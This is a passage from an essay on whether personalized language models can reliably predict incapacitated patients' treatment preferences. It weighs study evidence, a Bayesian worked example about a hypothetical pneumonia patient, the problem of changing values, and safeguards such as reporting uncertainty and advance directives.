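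The closest test of a personalized language model asked real people about hypothetical illnesses. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), Sim, Quek and colleagues asked 15 people aged 41 to 68 to train an agent based on GPT-4o. Participants told it which activities and goals of care mattered to them, and how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. Then, in each of five scenarios, they decided whether they would want CPR, an attempt to restart the heart, before seeing the agent's recommendation. Their answers and feedback from each round went into the next prompt.

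Participants said they agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 cases, or 86.7%, a figure that a National University of Singapore project page also quotes. But in nine of those cases, the agent had recommended the opposite of what the person had just chosen. Its recommendations matched people's own choices in 56 of 75 cases, or 75%. Predicting the most common choice in each scenario would have matched 53. That baseline is slightly inflated because it uses the same answers it predicts, but a three-case difference is too small to show that the agent's recommendations reflected anything specific to individuals.

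The nine changes of mind could mean that the agent helped people find their reflective view, or that a well-written explanation persuaded them to give up their own view. Nobody asked them again later. If they were persuaded to give up their own view, relatives could be at least as easy to persuade, since they know less about what the patient wants.

None of these studies trained a language model on a real patient's writing and compared its predictions with that patient's choices. Earp and colleagues wrote in 2026 that their prototype was not yet complete. They hope a longer interview about medical values could bring accuracy to about 85%, citing the original version of Park and colleagues' study. But that figure was the twins' accuracy divided by people's consistency in repeating their own answers, not the share of answers the twins got right. Marchegiani, arguing against the proposal, misreads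 a similar figure in the same way.

### A patient who never wrote about ventilators

Suppose Teresa, who is 74, has severe pneumonia and can't communicate. Her doctors could put her on a ventilator, a machine that would breathe for her for about two weeks, and they estimate a 40% chance that she would then recover and go home. Her letters describe how much she hated relying on neighbours after a hip operation and how important her religion is to her. They never mention ventilators or any similar treatment. A model predicts that she would refuse, which might involve these steps:

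| Step | What it rests on | What else could be true |
|---|---|---|
| She hates relying on other people | Letters | – |
| Two weeks on a ventilator would feel like that to her | Model | She might see it as her way back to living alone |
| Her religion matters to her | Letters | – |
| Her religion would allow her to refuse | Model | She might think refusing was wrong |
| If the two conflict, independence comes first | Model | Her religion might come first |
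| A 40% chance of going home is too low | Doctors for the 40%, model for "too low" | She might accept much worse odds |

The model could use Teresa's letters to explain either prediction in a way that sounds like her. It could write that she always valued her independence and trusted God, so she would not want a machine to keep her alive. It could just as easily write that she fought to stay in her own home and saw life as a gift, so she would want the chance to recover.

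The same problem can be expressed in numbers. Bayes' rule says how far the letters should change an estimate:

odds of accepting, given the letters = odds of accepting without them × (how common such letters are among people who would accept ÷ how common they are among people who would refuse)

Suppose 70% of people in Teresa's situation would accept the ventilator, which gives odds of 7 to 3. If letters like hers are twice as common among people who would refuse, the odds become 7 to 6, or a 54% chance that she would accept. Starting from a different default or giving the letters more weight changes the result:

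| Chance of accepting before reading the letters | Letters twice as common among refusers | Letters three times as common among refusers |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 54% | 44% |
| 50% (the model's default) | 33% | 25% |

Only one of the four results favours the ventilator, although Teresa's letters are the same in all of them. A survey could establish the starting figure. To measure how much weight to give the letters, researchers would need both letters and treatment choices from many people. Without those data, the model has to supply the weight as well.

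### Holding to someone's values or following their development

The views in Teresa's letters might also change over the years. Marchegiani imagines a patient, Alice, who belonged for most of her life to a church that considers it a sin to withdraw life support from paralysed people. She recently told a friend that she was losing her faith, but kept expressing her old views to her family because she feared their judgement. Marchegiani expects a fine-tuned model to repeat the old view because it appears more often in the record. Giving recent statements more weight would not correct this, because Alice expressed both views at about the same time.

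*Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (Lang, 2025) discusses a similar problem for AI advisers that aim to help people live better by their own standards. Lang prefers them to advisers with a fixed moral theory because the latter cannot adapt as a user's values develop. The proposed adviser would model both the user as they are and the person they hope to become, then give advice likely to bring the user closer to being that person. If a user asked whether to eat a meat dish offered by a generous host, for example, the adviser would compare the two models before answering.

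This requires a choice that Lang calls the Anchoring Problem. An adviser can "drop anchor" by keeping to the values the user started with, but it may then hold them to beliefs they have good reason to abandon. Or it can "chase the horizon" by adjusting to whatever the user now values or hopes to become, and risk mistaking a moment of weakness for a real change of values. People's hopes for themselves can also be vague, contradictory or unrealistic, and they change over time. Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, add that some values come into being only when a person makes a choice. In those cases, even a complete record of the person's past would not contain the answer.

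Lang proposes that the adviser and user reason together. The adviser would point out conflicts between what users say they value, what they hope to value and how they behave, and would not accept a radical change of direction without a strong reason. It would leave the decision to the user. This seems sensible for someone who can respond, although the adviser's idea of what a user will conclude could influence what they do conclude.

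An incapacitated patient can't take part in such a conversation. Substituted judgment usually relies on the patient's views from when they could last decide, but that doesn't settle which of Alice's two views to use. To work out what she would eventually have concluded, the model would have to predict where her doubts would have led, which is a much larger extrapolation. She might have left the church, returned to it, or kept its teaching on life support for other reasons. The earlier objections to convergence on questions of value also apply to the claim that careful thought would lead most people to the same answer here.

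### Ways to present a prediction

The simplest safeguard is to show the model's default beside its prediction. Suppose the model starts from 50% and predicts a 33% chance that Teresa would accept the ventilator. Her family could then see that her letters lowered the prediction by 17 points. If there is a survey, they should also see its figure of 70%, because it shows that the model started 20 points too low. The comparison can't show whether the model read the letters correctly, and a prediction close to the default isn't necessarily wrong.

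Reporting uncertainty would also help, as Earp and colleagues recommend. But a single figure of 50% could mean either that Teresa would be torn or that the model cannot predict what she would want, and her family would need to know which. Asking the model the same question many times would measure only its consistency. It would be more useful to report the range of results under different reasonable assumptions, which in Teresa's case is 25% to 54%.

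A model could also decline to answer when that range includes both yes and no, or when the record contains nothing about similar treatments. Marchegiani's search tool never makes a prediction. Withholding a prediction prevents false confidence, but someone still has to decide. Teresa's relatives could read her letters and discuss them, but a patient with no family would depend on doctors who may never have met them. Even a weak prediction might then be better than none, if the doctors knew how weak it was.

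*Asking the person in advance* is the only one of these safeguards that can replace the model's assumptions with the person's own answers. Earp and colleagues discuss a suggestion that a model could draft an advance directive for the person to correct while they are well. Teresa could say whether two weeks on a ventilator would bother her and what her religion requires. She could also reason with an adviser in the way Lang proposes. The experience of Sim and colleagues' participants suggests she should write down her own choice before seeing the draft, because a persuasive explanation might change it.

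Advance directives have had limited success so far. Many people never complete one, and a review cited by Earp and colleagues found no evidence that planning ahead makes people's care more likely to match their goals. Teresa's views could also change, so someone would need to ask her again, especially after a serious illness. In the same conversation, she could say whether she wants anyone to use a predictor, and whether its prediction or her family's judgment should take precedence. Earp and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to involving their families after learning how often surrogates don't know what patients want.
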